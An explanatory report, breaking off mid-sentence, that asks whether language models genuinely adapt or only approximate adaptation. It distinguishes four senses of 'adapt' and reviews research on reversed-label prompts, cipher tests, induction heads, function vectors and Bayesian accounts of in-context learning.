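# Whether language models adapt or only approximate adaptation, and how to describe them

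## What is in dispute when people ask whether a language model adapts?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, estimate which words are likely to come next in a text. By doing this repeatedly, they can hold a conversation or write software. People describe these programs in two ways that seem to compete. In one description, a language model is a statistical approximator that fits the probabilities in an enormous body of human writing and gives whatever answers that writing makes likely. In the other, a language model can itself adapt to what it encounters, including problems it was not given during training.

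The two descriptions are less opposed than they sound, since a system could in principle adapt by fitting probabilities. Much of the dispute comes from the word "adapt", which people use both for a phone screen that dims at night and for a species that survives an ice age. A language model might adapt in one sense and not the other.

### How a language model works

A model receives text as tokens, which are short pieces of text that each have a number. These pieces need not mean anything by themselves. For example, a common tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026).

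*Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) explains that a language model, in the strict sense, is a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each token that could come next. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) gives the example of "Elephants don't play", which ChatGPT completes with "chess". A loop around the model picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The context is the model's entire input at that moment: instructions, examples, earlier turns of the conversation and the tokens it has just produced. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could take 2,048 tokens of context, and current models can take far more.

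A language model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns tokens into probabilities. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Weights start out random. In pre-training, the training program runs a stretch of text through the network, compares the predicted next token with the real one, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens this way. In post-training, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant by training it further on examples of instructions and good responses, on human ratings of its answers, and on rewards for solutions that a program can check, as in mathematics or code.

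The weights then normally stay the same while people use the model. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Nothing the model processes leaves a trace in it, and the only record is the text that the loop feeds back. Developers do update their products after release, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions further fine-tuning (more training of an existing model) and access to databases of recent facts. But the developer makes any changes to the weights, in a separate round of training.

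A model is also different from the product around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. An agent system also lets a model act over many steps. According to Barandiaran and Almendros, engineers build such systems by adding memory, planning, rounds of self-correction, tools such as a web browser, and exchanges with other agents. Shanahan complains that people say "large language model" for both the function and the whole application. The distinction matters for adaptation because a bare model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, whereas an agent system can write a note to a file on Monday and place it in the model's context on Tuesday.

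### A small case: "delightful"

Suppose a prompt labels "wonderful" negative and "dreadful" positive, then asks for the label of "delightful", which would be positive in ordinary English. I doubt anyone would deny that a model that answers "negative" has adjusted to the two examples, but people disagree about what to call that adjustment.

Not every model follows reversed labels, and few do so this consistently. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports a larger version of the test, in which the prompt held examples with reversed labels and the researchers scored the answers against the true ones, so a model that followed the reversal perfectly would score zero. Large models scored below random guessing, which means they followed the reversal at least in part. Small models kept to the usual meanings, and the GPT-3 models scored at the level of guessing. Post-training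 also matters. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training models to follow instructions weakened their ability to follow reversed labels, and that tuning them to treat labels as arbitrary symbols restored it on some tasks.

Small models still struggle with reversed labels in more recent work. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. One model with 8 billion weights labelled over 90% of film reviews correctly when the prompt held no examples, leaving aside answers that matched no label. After eight examples with reversed labels, it gave the reversed label about 52% of the time, which is close to chance with two labels. The examples had moved the model away from its usual answers, but it had not adopted the new rule. Krishna Kumar also reports a "semantic override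 rate" of exactly zero, but the rate can only be zero because it counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible.

Given enough examples, a model in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) adopted reversed labels for sentences from financial news, though it needed many more examples than it needed to adopt a persona. The model that flips "delightful" after two examples is therefore a simplification, but a useful one because it leaves no doubt about the facts of the case.

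### Four senses of "adapt"

The word "adapt" covers at least four things a system might do. The division below is a working one for this report, and other writers divide the subject differently.

| Sense | What it requires | Everyday case | Biological case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context sensitivity | Output changes with the context in a way that fits it better | A phone screen dims in a dark room | A pupil widens in dim light |
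| Task acquisition | The system comes to do a task that its training did not cover | A card player hears the rules of an unfamiliar game and plays a hand | An octopus works out how to unscrew a jar to reach the crab inside |
| Lasting learning | The change persists and improves later behaviour in new situations | A cook burns one dish in a new oven and sets it lower for all the others | A jay gets sick from a monarch butterfly and afterwards refuses others that look like it |
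| Self-maintaining adaptation | The system regulates its dealings with its surroundings by norms that arise from keeping itself in existence | A hiker turns back while there is still enough water for the return | A bacterium swims towards the sugar it lives on |

These can occur together, and in animals they usually do. The octopus may well remember the jar next week, and it opens jars because it has to eat. A machine can more easily have some of these without the others. A thermostat is sensitive to its surroundings and has a norm, say 20 degrees, but the owner chose the number and the thermostat's survival doesn't depend on keeping the room at that temperature.

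The model that answers "negative" is clearly sensitive to context, because its answer changed with the examples and fits them better than "positive" would. This is a modest finding, since a phone screen that adjusts its brightness to the surrounding light is also sensitive to context.

Experts disagree about task acquisition. Reversing labels is a new task only if training covered nothing like it, and human writing contains plenty of codes, sarcasm and games of opposites. According to Krishna Kumar, some researchers hold that the model learns a new mapping from the examples in such cases, while others hold that the examples only refine a way of sorting words that the model already learned in pre-training. Both accounts can fit the same answer from the model, so it takes further experiments to tell them apart.

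The bare model shows no lasting learning here, because it answers "positive" again once the two examples are removed. An agent system could save the reversed rule to a file and apply it to new words a week later. We would then have to decide whether a change in the file is a change in the system. The model does not show self-maintaining adaptation either, because nothing happens to it if it gets the label wrong, whereas a bacterium that keeps swimming the wrong way starves. Some philosophers think this difference decides whether a system is an agent at all.

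### When people agree on the facts

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when the parties agree on the relevant facts and differ only over the language for describing them. In William James's famous example, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. Everyone agrees on how the man and the squirrel moved, but they disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if going round means being north of it, then east, then south, then west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it.

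An engineer and a biologist could agree on all the facts of the "delightful" case and still disagree about whether the model adapted. Both know that the weights did not change, that the model would have answered "positive" without the examples, and that it will do so again once they are gone. The engineer says that the model adapted, because its output came to fit a new situation. The biologist says that it did not, because the system is exactly what it was before. If the engineer instead said "context sensitivity" and the biologist said "no lasting learning", both would be right.

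Part of the debate is about facts rather than words. Whether the model applies a rule it derived from the examples or a pattern it learned in training depends on what happens inside it, and no choice of words will settle that. Disputes about words can also matter. Shanahan prefers asking how to use words to asking what a thing "really" is, but he says this leaves plenty of room for argument over which uses are appropriate.

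Lawmakers, for instance, have to choose a use of the word. The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system partly as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describe adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system's behaviour change during use, so that the same input may later give a different result. The "delightful" case probably fails that test, because the two examples are part of the input and the same full prompt gives the same probabilities every time. But someone who counts only the word "delightful" as the input, and the examples as something the system has been through, will see the same input give a different result. The guidelines also mention finding patterns beyond the original training data, which sounds more like task acquisition. For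 now the classification has little legal effect, because the guidelines are not binding and a system can meet the Act's definition without being adaptive. A law that imposed special duties on adaptive systems would need a more exact definition of adaptiveness.

### Inflationary and deflationary views

The argument over "adapt" reflects a wider one about what sort of thing a language model is. Barandiaran and Almendros divide the answers into inflationary views, which treat the models as close to or above human beings, and deflationary views, which treat them as close to simple mathematical or mechanical devices. They put the engineer Blake Lemoine's description of a model as a "fully sentient person" at the inflationary end, "stochastic parrots" and a "blurry JPEG of the web" at the deflationary end, and plainer terms such as "learners" somewhere in the middle. They themselves deny that language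 models are autonomous agents, but they also think the deflationary labels miss what the models can do.

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same terms but defines inflationism more broadly. An inflationist holds that at least some attributions of mental states to language models are accurate or appropriate, and a deflationist denies it. Someone who thinks that a model knows where Paris is but feels nothing would therefore count as an inflationist, though Barandiaran and Almendros would see that person as a moderate. Grzankowski and colleagues defend roughly that view. They would allow talk of knowledge, belief and desire where these make modest demands, and they urge more caution about consciousness. They call the distinction rough because most writers argue about a single capacity at a time. That seems right for adaptation too, since a person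 can be deflationary about understanding and still hold that models acquire new tasks.

### Why the choice of words matters

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits to something that is not human. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, apply the term to AI whether or not the system's design or behaviour warrants the attribution. I think this usage is better because defining anthropomorphism as a mistake would prejudge a question that should be settled by evidence. "Adapt" is not an especially human word, but people easily move from it to "learn" and then to "understand". Grammar can encourage this. In Freire and colleagues' example, "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb suggests an intentional speaker.

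Loose wording can cause practical problems for people who build with models. A developer who hears that a model "learns from feedback" may expect today's correction to hold tomorrow, and so leave out the memory that would make it hold. In research, Freire and colleagues warn, experts who use intentional language can assume the understanding that is in question. Keller and Eisenmann see the same fault in critics who infer from a simple training objective that nothing complicated can be going on inside the model. They also cite the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that describing a language model as a mind affects how people use it and how they write and apply laws about it.

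Users may treat a fluent system as a friend or a trusted expert before anyone has shown that it has the capacities such trust requires. Deflationary language is also risky, and Barandiaran and Almendros think this risk is growing. People who hear that only simple statistics lie behind the hype may conclude that most of the danger is in believing it, and then overlook what the systems can do.

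## What does it mean to call a language model a statistical approximator?

Pre-training optimizes a language model's weights only for how much probability they give to the text in the training data. The idea that a language model is "just statistics" starts from this fact, but people disagree about how much follows from it.

### The prediction objective

Developers score a model's predictions with a quantity called log loss. For each token in a stretch of text, they take the probability that the model gave to that token, given all the tokens before it, and then take minus the logarithm of that probability. Training looks for weights that make the sum of these numbers as small as possible:

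loss = −log P(x₁) − log P(x₂ | x₁) − log P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) − …

Here x₁ is the first token, and P(x₂ | x₁) is the probability of the second token given the first. A token adds almost nothing to the loss if its probability is near 1 and a great deal if it is near 0.

Suppose the training text reads "salt and pepper." and the model has "salt and" as its context. The model gives "pepper" a probability of 0.5 and, after "pepper", gives the full stop a probability of 0.4. With natural logarithms, the loss on these two tokens is 0.69 + 0.92 = 1.61. A training step then adjusts the weights, raising the probabilities to, say, 0.6 and 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.51 + 0.69 = 1.20. The probability of the whole ending is the product of the two probabilities, so it rises from 0.2 to 0.3. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) applies the same rule to strings of any length.

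The word "approximator" fits because a model gets the lowest loss by matching the frequencies in the text. Suppose "salt and" is followed by "pepper" 80% of the time and "vinegar" 20% of the time. A model that gives "pepper" a probability of 0.99 and "vinegar" 0.01 has an average loss of 0.93, mostly because it gives "vinegar" so little probability. A model that gives "pepper" exactly 0.8 and "vinegar" 0.2 has an average loss of 0.50, the lowest possible.

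Unlike "salt and", a particular page of text has usually never occurred before, so the model has no frequency to copy and has to give probabilities to continuations that nobody has written. To minimise its loss, a model that predicts one token at a time must also produce coherent paragraphs, not only choose each word well. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that if a test can distinguish a model's longer passages from real text, the model's next-token loss can still be reduced.

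### Three claims under one label

Calling a language model a statistical approximator can mean that developers trained it to match the probabilities of text, which nobody disputes for pre-training. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy makes a similar point when he says that developers are building "ghosts" of human writing rather than animals. The label can also be a claim about how the model computes its answers, for instance by combining phrases that often occur together. People also often use it to say that the model cannot do something, such as understand, reason or adapt.

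Some of these claims can be true when others are false. Two networks could be trained on sums such as "23 + 45 = 68", and one might store each sum as a separate fact while the other learns to add digits and carry. Both could have a very low loss on their training sums, but only the second could solve new ones. The training objective doesn't determine the method a network learns. Keller and Eisenmann make a similar point about evolution, where the simple pressures to survive and reproduce led to animals that defend territory and form social bonds.

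Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, gives one of the clearest deflationary accounts, though he has since clarified his wording. Suppose a model continues "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong". He argues that the user is really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text, even though the user seems to be asking about the Moon. The model continues "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star" in the same way, and those words don't state a fact. He adds that his point holds even after developers fine-tune the model with human feedback.

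He allows that training may have produced unexpected mechanisms inside the model. Whatever those mechanisms are, he denies that a bare model has beliefs, because it has no access to the world to check its words against. This is a serious argument about belief, but it is weaker against adaptation, because a model does not need access to the Moon to change its answer to suit the examples in its context.

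### Stochastic parrots

The best-known deflationary phrase, "stochastic parrots", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued against building ever larger models. Much of the paper is about the environmental impact of training and the biases in web text, but the title refers to an argument about meaning. They argue that training text contains only the form of language, meaning which words occur with which, so a model trained on it stitches words together according to how they tend to combine, without reference to what they mean. If the result seems coherent, they argue, it is because readers are used to assuming that somebody meant something by the words.

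Shanahan illustrates this with an example in which Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says Burundi. She then asks BOT, a simple program built on a language model, and gets the same answer. Bob knows Alice, knows what she wants to find out and intends to tell her. If she doubts him, he can check a map. BOT has no intention to inform anyone, and in its simple form it cannot check a map.

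The parrot argument is much stronger on meaning than on adaptation. Bender and colleagues may be right that a model doesn't know what delight is, but it can still follow reversed labels for "delightful". *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) also points out that calling a model a parrot is different from calling it a next-token predictor. Parrots copy sounds without predicting anything, while a system that predicts words could in principle be sensitive to meaning.

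### Embers of autoregression

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) derived testable predictions from the deflationary view. (Autoregression means predicting each token from the ones before it.) They start with Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year and has to find them again. It does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, which depends much less on buried seeds. A system's abilities reflect the problem it developed to solve, so a network trained to predict internet text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

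Shift ciphers are a good test. A shift cipher replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so with a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Each message has exactly one correct decoding, and the method is the same whether or not the message makes sense. The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, made a less likely version of each by swapping in odd words, and then shuffled the words of that version to get a very unlikely one. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

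GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences and 13% of the very unlikely ones. When the researchers put a strange word in an ordinary sentence, GPT-4 often replaced it with the expected one, turning "a bridge of their owl" into "a bridge of their own".

The frequency of the task mattered too. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. A shift of 2 isn't especially hard, but it is rare on the internet, where a shift of 13 is about 60 times more common. GPT-4 also put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order. With numbers, it scored 82% for ascending order and 80% for descending order, which appear in web text about equally often.

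McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of likely answers with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output)

For a perfect decoder, P(input | output) is zero for every sentence except the right one, so it doesn't matter how common that sentence is. An imperfect decoder gives several sentences a nonzero P(input | output), so its choice also depends on P(output), the likelihood of each sentence as ordinary text. The researchers suppose only that training on prediction pushes models towards behaving as if they did this calculation, not that they actually carry it out.

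They also claim only that some cases are harder for models than others, and deny that their results show what models can't do. The later journal version by McCoy, Yao and colleagues, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, reports similar effects across five models, including Claude 3 and Llama 3. This evidence supports a claim about how the models computed their answers, at least to the extent that the likelihood of ordinary text affected answers where it should have been irrelevant. It gives much less support to a claim about what they can't do. McCoy and colleagues compare the models with the human spine, which evolved for life on four legs and causes trouble for people who live on two. That trouble is evidence of how the spine evolved, but it doesn't show that people can't walk on two legs.

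### What later models do

These scores predate reasoning models, which came after GPT-4 and work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave an early reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, some of the same tests. It often did better than the earlier models, but it was still more accurate when the correct answer was a more likely piece of text. On shift ciphers, its accuracy rose from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

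The difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared with o1-preview. GPT-4 had correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 76% of the time and from the second letters 3% of the time, whereas o1-preview scored 100% and 99.9%. The tests might have become too easy to show a difference, so the researchers made some of them harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was again better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. It also used far more tokens on second-letter acronyms than on first-letter ones.

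Published results on the original sentences seem to stop with o1-preview, which is two years old. Similar tests suggest that rare shifts no longer cause models much trouble. In *Strategy-Induct*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) tested models on all 25 possible shifts with a short prompt to reason step by step. GPT-4o decoded 79.5% of the messages, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, decoded 98.4% at its highest setting. But each message was a single seven-letter word chosen for being likely, so the test doesn't measure how well models produce unlikely answers.

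Nonsense words are among the least likely answers. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ-32B often failed to reach a final answer within its token limit because its reasoning kept returning to the fact that the decoded text wasn't English. DeepSeek-R1 digressed in a similar way on one message that decoded to nonsense, but it decoded the message correctly.

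Familiar facts have a similar effect. In *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026), researchers changed the facts in a database and asked models the same questions as before. The models could often read a single altered value correctly, but when a question required several steps through the tables, they were more likely to give the answer that would have been right in the real world. Stronger models did better but did not close the gap.

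Models may have improved on rare tasks partly because they have grown larger. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) planted tasks in training text at controlled frequencies and found that larger models learned rare tasks that smaller ones did not. A limitation that shrinks with size and further training is hard to describe as one that statistical systems can't overcome.

### Are models more than next-token predictors?

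Grzankowski, Downes and Forber accept that models produce text by predicting tokens, but object to saying that they "just" predict tokens. If only the lowest level of description counted, they argue, we would say the computer was multiplying numbers, not predicting tokens. We call a model a token predictor because its developers optimised it to predict tokens, and by the same standard further optimisation can make it something else. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but became a toy after children played with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds. In their view, WD-40 remains a water displacer even though many people use it as a lubricant, because its maker never redesigned it for lubrication. Language models are like Play-Doh because developers train them further to answer questions and give advice.

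This argument doesn't apply to a model that has only had pre-training, which would still be like WD-40. The argument is also about what a thing is for, while the dispute about adaptation is mostly about what models can do. WD-40 will quieten a squeaky hinge whatever its official function.

They also argue that token prediction alone can't explain why models differ in what they can do. Suppose one model can answer questions about baseball and another can give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so to explain why the baseball model is no help with whisking an egg, we need to look at the relations among tokens that each model has learned. They compare saying that a model "just" predicts tokens with the gene's-eye view in biology, which treats genes as the only things that natural selection acts on. Organisms copy genes, but the organisms themselves find food or fail to, so a biologist who looked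 only at genes would miss much of the explanation.

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding that a system can't do something merely because of how it can be described. An example is arguing that a piano can't produce harmony because it is only hammers hitting strings. One could dismiss the brain as firing neurons in the same way. To show that a system lacks an ability, a critic needs evidence that a system fitting the description can't have it. If a program is only a table of sums up to 100, there is very good reason to expect it to fail at 250 + 250. "It only predicts tokens" is a much weaker reason to expect failure, because many different kinds of computation can predict tokens.

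The label also fits less well when developers train a model with rewards. For example, if a program rewards correct solutions to mathematics problems, training makes the tokens in those solutions more probable. The model no longer has a text to match, and a solution that no human would have written earns the full reward if the answer is right. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) suggests that o1's better reasoning probably depends on this kind of training. The trained model still returns a probability for each token, but these probabilities no longer estimate how a human text would continue.

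In an agent system, the probabilities also help determine what happens next. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that next-token prediction can serve as a policy, a rule for choosing actions, once a program carries out the model's output and feeds back the result. One such system, GeneGPT, could query genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without tools scored between 0 and 0.44.

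But reward training doesn't erase the underlying text predictor. Many methods penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, and the model may already have much of the ability before reward training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reward training and right afterwards. The researchers drew 64 answers to each problem from the earlier version of the model and concluded that the training had mainly made correct solutions more probable rather than creating them. A longer training run did modestly improve reasoning.

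### If it approximates adaptation, does it adapt?

Imitating a process sometimes means actually carrying it out, so "it does not adapt" doesn't follow from "it only approximates adaptation", though people often infer it. A calculator that imitates human addition really does add, even though its circuits are nothing like a clerk with a pencil. Addition is a relation between inputs and outputs, and any system that reliably produces that relation adds. But a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, as the philosopher John Searle pointed out in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), because a storm is made of wind and water and the simulation contains neither.

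The definition of context sensitivity, like that of addition, doesn't specify how a system produces the fitting output. A model that approximates context sensitivity well is therefore context-sensitive. Even a poor approximation gives a model some context sensitivity, as with the small model that gave reversed labels only about half the time.

Task acquisition is harder, because it includes a condition about the past. Suppose two students hand in identical, perfect exam papers in a subject neither has studied. One worked out the method from the examples on the exam, and the other had seen the answers the week before. Only the first acquired a new task. Similarly, a model can appear to acquire a task that was already in its training data, whether or not its methods are statistical. GPT-4's cipher results look suspicious in this respect, because a system with a general procedure for shifting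 letters should be able to handle a shift of 2 if it can handle shifts of 1 and 3.

Lasting learning requires a system to retain something afterwards. A chatbot that replies "Thanks, I'll remember that" but keeps no record of the correction has only simulated lasting learning. An agent system that saves the correction to a file at least meets this requirement.

Self-maintaining adaptation is the kind most like the storm. A simulated bacterium that runs out of simulated sugar doesn't starve, and a model can write movingly about hunger without needing to eat. The biologist Johannes Jaeger's phrase "algorithmic mimicry" seems to fit best here. A robot that had to find its own electricity or stop working would be different, because it would really need power.

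### Block's lookup-table machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines an extreme version of the student who had seen the answers. Programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour and store them all in a machine. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with everything said so far and prints the next line. The machine would talk as well as a person, but Block thinks it would have the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking.

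Nobody could build this machine, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ strings of just twenty tokens, and the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. GPT-3's 175 billion weights could hold almost none of such a table. A real model therefore has to produce many of its answers without having stored them. It might combine memorized fragments, apply a rule that works only in familiar cases, or carry out a general procedure, and it might do different things for different questions.

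Block's machine would pass the "delightful" test, because its table would include the conversation with the two reversed labels. It would count as sensitive to context, since that depends only on its outputs. But it would not have acquired a task, because the programmers had already put the answer in the table. More questions wouldn't reveal this, because the table covers those too. With a real model, researchers can also control the training text, so that they know which tasks that text left out, and examine the computation that leads from the examples to the answer.

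## What happens inside a model when it adjusts to its context?

When two examples in the prompt change a model's answer for "delightful" from "positive" to "negative", the weights stay the same. The change has to come from the activations, the numbers the model computes as it turns the prompt into an answer. Researchers can record activations, and they can switch some off or copy them from one prompt to another to see how this affects the answer.

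Most of this research is about in-context learning, in which a model improves at a task using examples or feedback in its context, with no change to its weights. Using this standard term doesn't commit anyone to the view that models really learn this way.

### How tokens influence one another

Most language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a score for every earlier token and mixes in information from the tokens with high scores. A small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's vector separately. Heads and MLPs add their results to the vector instead of replacing it, so later layers can use what earlier ones computed. After the last layer, the model turns the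 final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

### Induction heads

Suppose a story mentions "Tamsin Okoro" once and later contains "Tamsin" again. "Okoro" is a good guess for the next word, even if the name never appeared in training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain how two attention heads can produce this guess (treating each name as one token):

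1. In an earlier layer, one head adds information to each token's vector about the token just before it. The vector for "Okoro" now also records "Tamsin".
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the second "Tamsin", with these records. "Okoro" gets a high score because its record matches.
3. The induction head copies "Okoro" forward and raises its probability as the next token.

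The same procedure works for any pair of tokens. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by running a model on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where a table of word frequencies from the training text would not help predict the next token. In part two of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner compare the place where the previous token is stored to a variable in a computer program, because its content changes while the procedure that reads it stays the same.

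Olsson and colleagues also suggest that some heads match tokens that are similar but not identical. Such a head could match "delightful" with "wonderful" and copy the label "negative". The model would then give the reversed label without representing a reversal, so a correct answer is weak evidence that it has worked out the rule.

The evidence for induction heads comes from 34 transformers that researchers examined during training. Early in training, models with more than one layer formed induction heads and at the same time became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Changing the architecture in a way that shifted when the heads could form also shifted when this improvement occurred. Switching the heads off in small models removed much of the improvement. The evidence for large models was mostly correlational, so the hypothesis that induction heads account for most of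 their in-context learning was much less secure.

### Function vectors

Copying can't explain every case, because a model given the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, early:" may answer "late", which appears nowhere in the prompt. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for activations that encode the task itself, such as "give the opposite".

They first ran models on many prompts that demonstrated a task and recorded the average output of each attention head. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its earlier average. If this made the right answer more likely, the head was probably carrying information about the task. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights and 448 attention heads, they kept the ten heads with the largest effect across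 tasks. A task's function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task.

The vector had a large effect on prompts that contained no examples. Given only a word, GPT-J did the intended task 5.5% of the time, averaged over six tasks such as giving antonyms and translating into French. Adding the function vector to its activations raised this to 57.5%. For the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, the rate rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only the questions that each model could answer correctly after ten ordinary examples. The antonym vector worked even on prompts for synonyms. After "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J gave an antonym 2.4% of the time without the vector and 52.7% with it.

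Adding the vector in a late layer had much less effect. Todd and colleagues infer that the vector triggers a procedure in the layers that follow rather than performing the task itself. For familiar tasks, the examples seem to select an ability already in the weights, which supports the view that models refine or retrieve what they learned in pre-training. But a test on antonyms and capital cities can't show what happens with an unfamiliar task.

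Researchers have disagreed about whether induction heads or function-vector heads matter more. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) argues that induction heads are important for both abstract patterns and ordinary language tasks. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two types in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Because a few heads did both jobs, the researchers left the strongest function-vector heads on when they switched off induction heads. In models with more than a billion weights, this reduced accuracy about as little as switching off heads at random. Switching off function-vector heads reduced accuracy far more, even when the induction heads were left on.

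Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Olsson and colleagues compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th, which is different from measuring its accuracy on a task after ten examples. On the first measure, induction heads did matter more in most of the models that Yin and Steinhardt tested. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads were induction heads earlier in training, and that none changed in the other direction. They speculate that the simple copying mechanism helps a model develop the more complex one.

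Researchers have found function vectors in some newer models but not in others. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explains that researchers can also take a similar signal, called a task vector, directly from a token's vector without choosing particular heads. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors tend to work only when taken from certain tokens, such as the colon just before an answer. The researchers could not get them to trigger tasks in Google's Gemma 3 models at all. The largest model that any of these groups examined internally is the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, so the mechanism could be different in today's most capable models.

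### The Bayesian account

A popular view is that the model uses the context as evidence about what kind of text it is dealing with. This describes what the whole computation achieves, rather than what parts such as heads and vectors do.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that documents hang together. A page of short biographies keeps giving names, nationalities and occupations, so a model that identifies the kind of page will predict it better. The same ability helps with a prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was", where the examples suggest that a nationality comes next. Xie and colleagues call the hidden feature that the examples share a concept. The model's prediction is an average over concepts, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

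P(answer | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

For the reversed labels, suppose there are only two concepts, "ordinary labels" and "reversed labels", and the model gives "reversed" a probability of 0.05 before it sees any examples. Suppose also that labels follow the concept 90% of the time, to allow for mistakes and sarcasm. An example such as "wonderful: negative" then has a probability of 0.9 under "reversed" and 0.1 under "ordinary", so it is nine times as likely under "reversed".

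Bayes' rule is easiest to apply with odds. The starting odds for "reversed" are 0.05 to 0.95, or 1 to 19. Each example multiplies the odds by nine, so they become 9 to 19, then 81 to 19, then 729 to 19. The last column below is the resulting probability of labelling "delightful" negative.

| Examples in the prompt | Probability of "reversed" | Probability of answering "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
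| 1 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.975 | 0.88 |

After two examples, the probability of "reversed" is 0.81. The chance of answering "negative" is 0.81 × 0.9 + 0.19 × 0.1, or about 0.75. The answer flips between the first example and the second, although each example only applies the same multiplication.

If the starting probability of "reversed" were zero, no number of examples would help, because nine times zero is zero. Xie and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the training text contains the concept behind the prompt. On this account, a model selects a concept rather than inventing one. Whether this rules out learning new tasks depends on what counts as a concept. A model trained on film reviews and, separately, on games of opposites might give a small probability to the combination even if the training text never combined them. The mathematics doesn't determine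 how wide a model's range of concepts is.

Xie and colleagues proved their result for an idealised predictor that perfectly fits training text generated by a simple kind of random process. They also trained small networks on artificial text of this type, and the networks learned from examples in the prompt. Larger networks made better use of the examples than smaller ones with the same pre-training loss, a finding that goes beyond the theory.

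### How closely do real models follow Bayes' rule?

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* tests a version of this account on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. In the calculation above, every example adds the same amount to the logarithm of the odds. In Llama, later examples added less than earlier ones, so the researchers replaced the number of examples, N, with the smaller quantity N^(1 − α).

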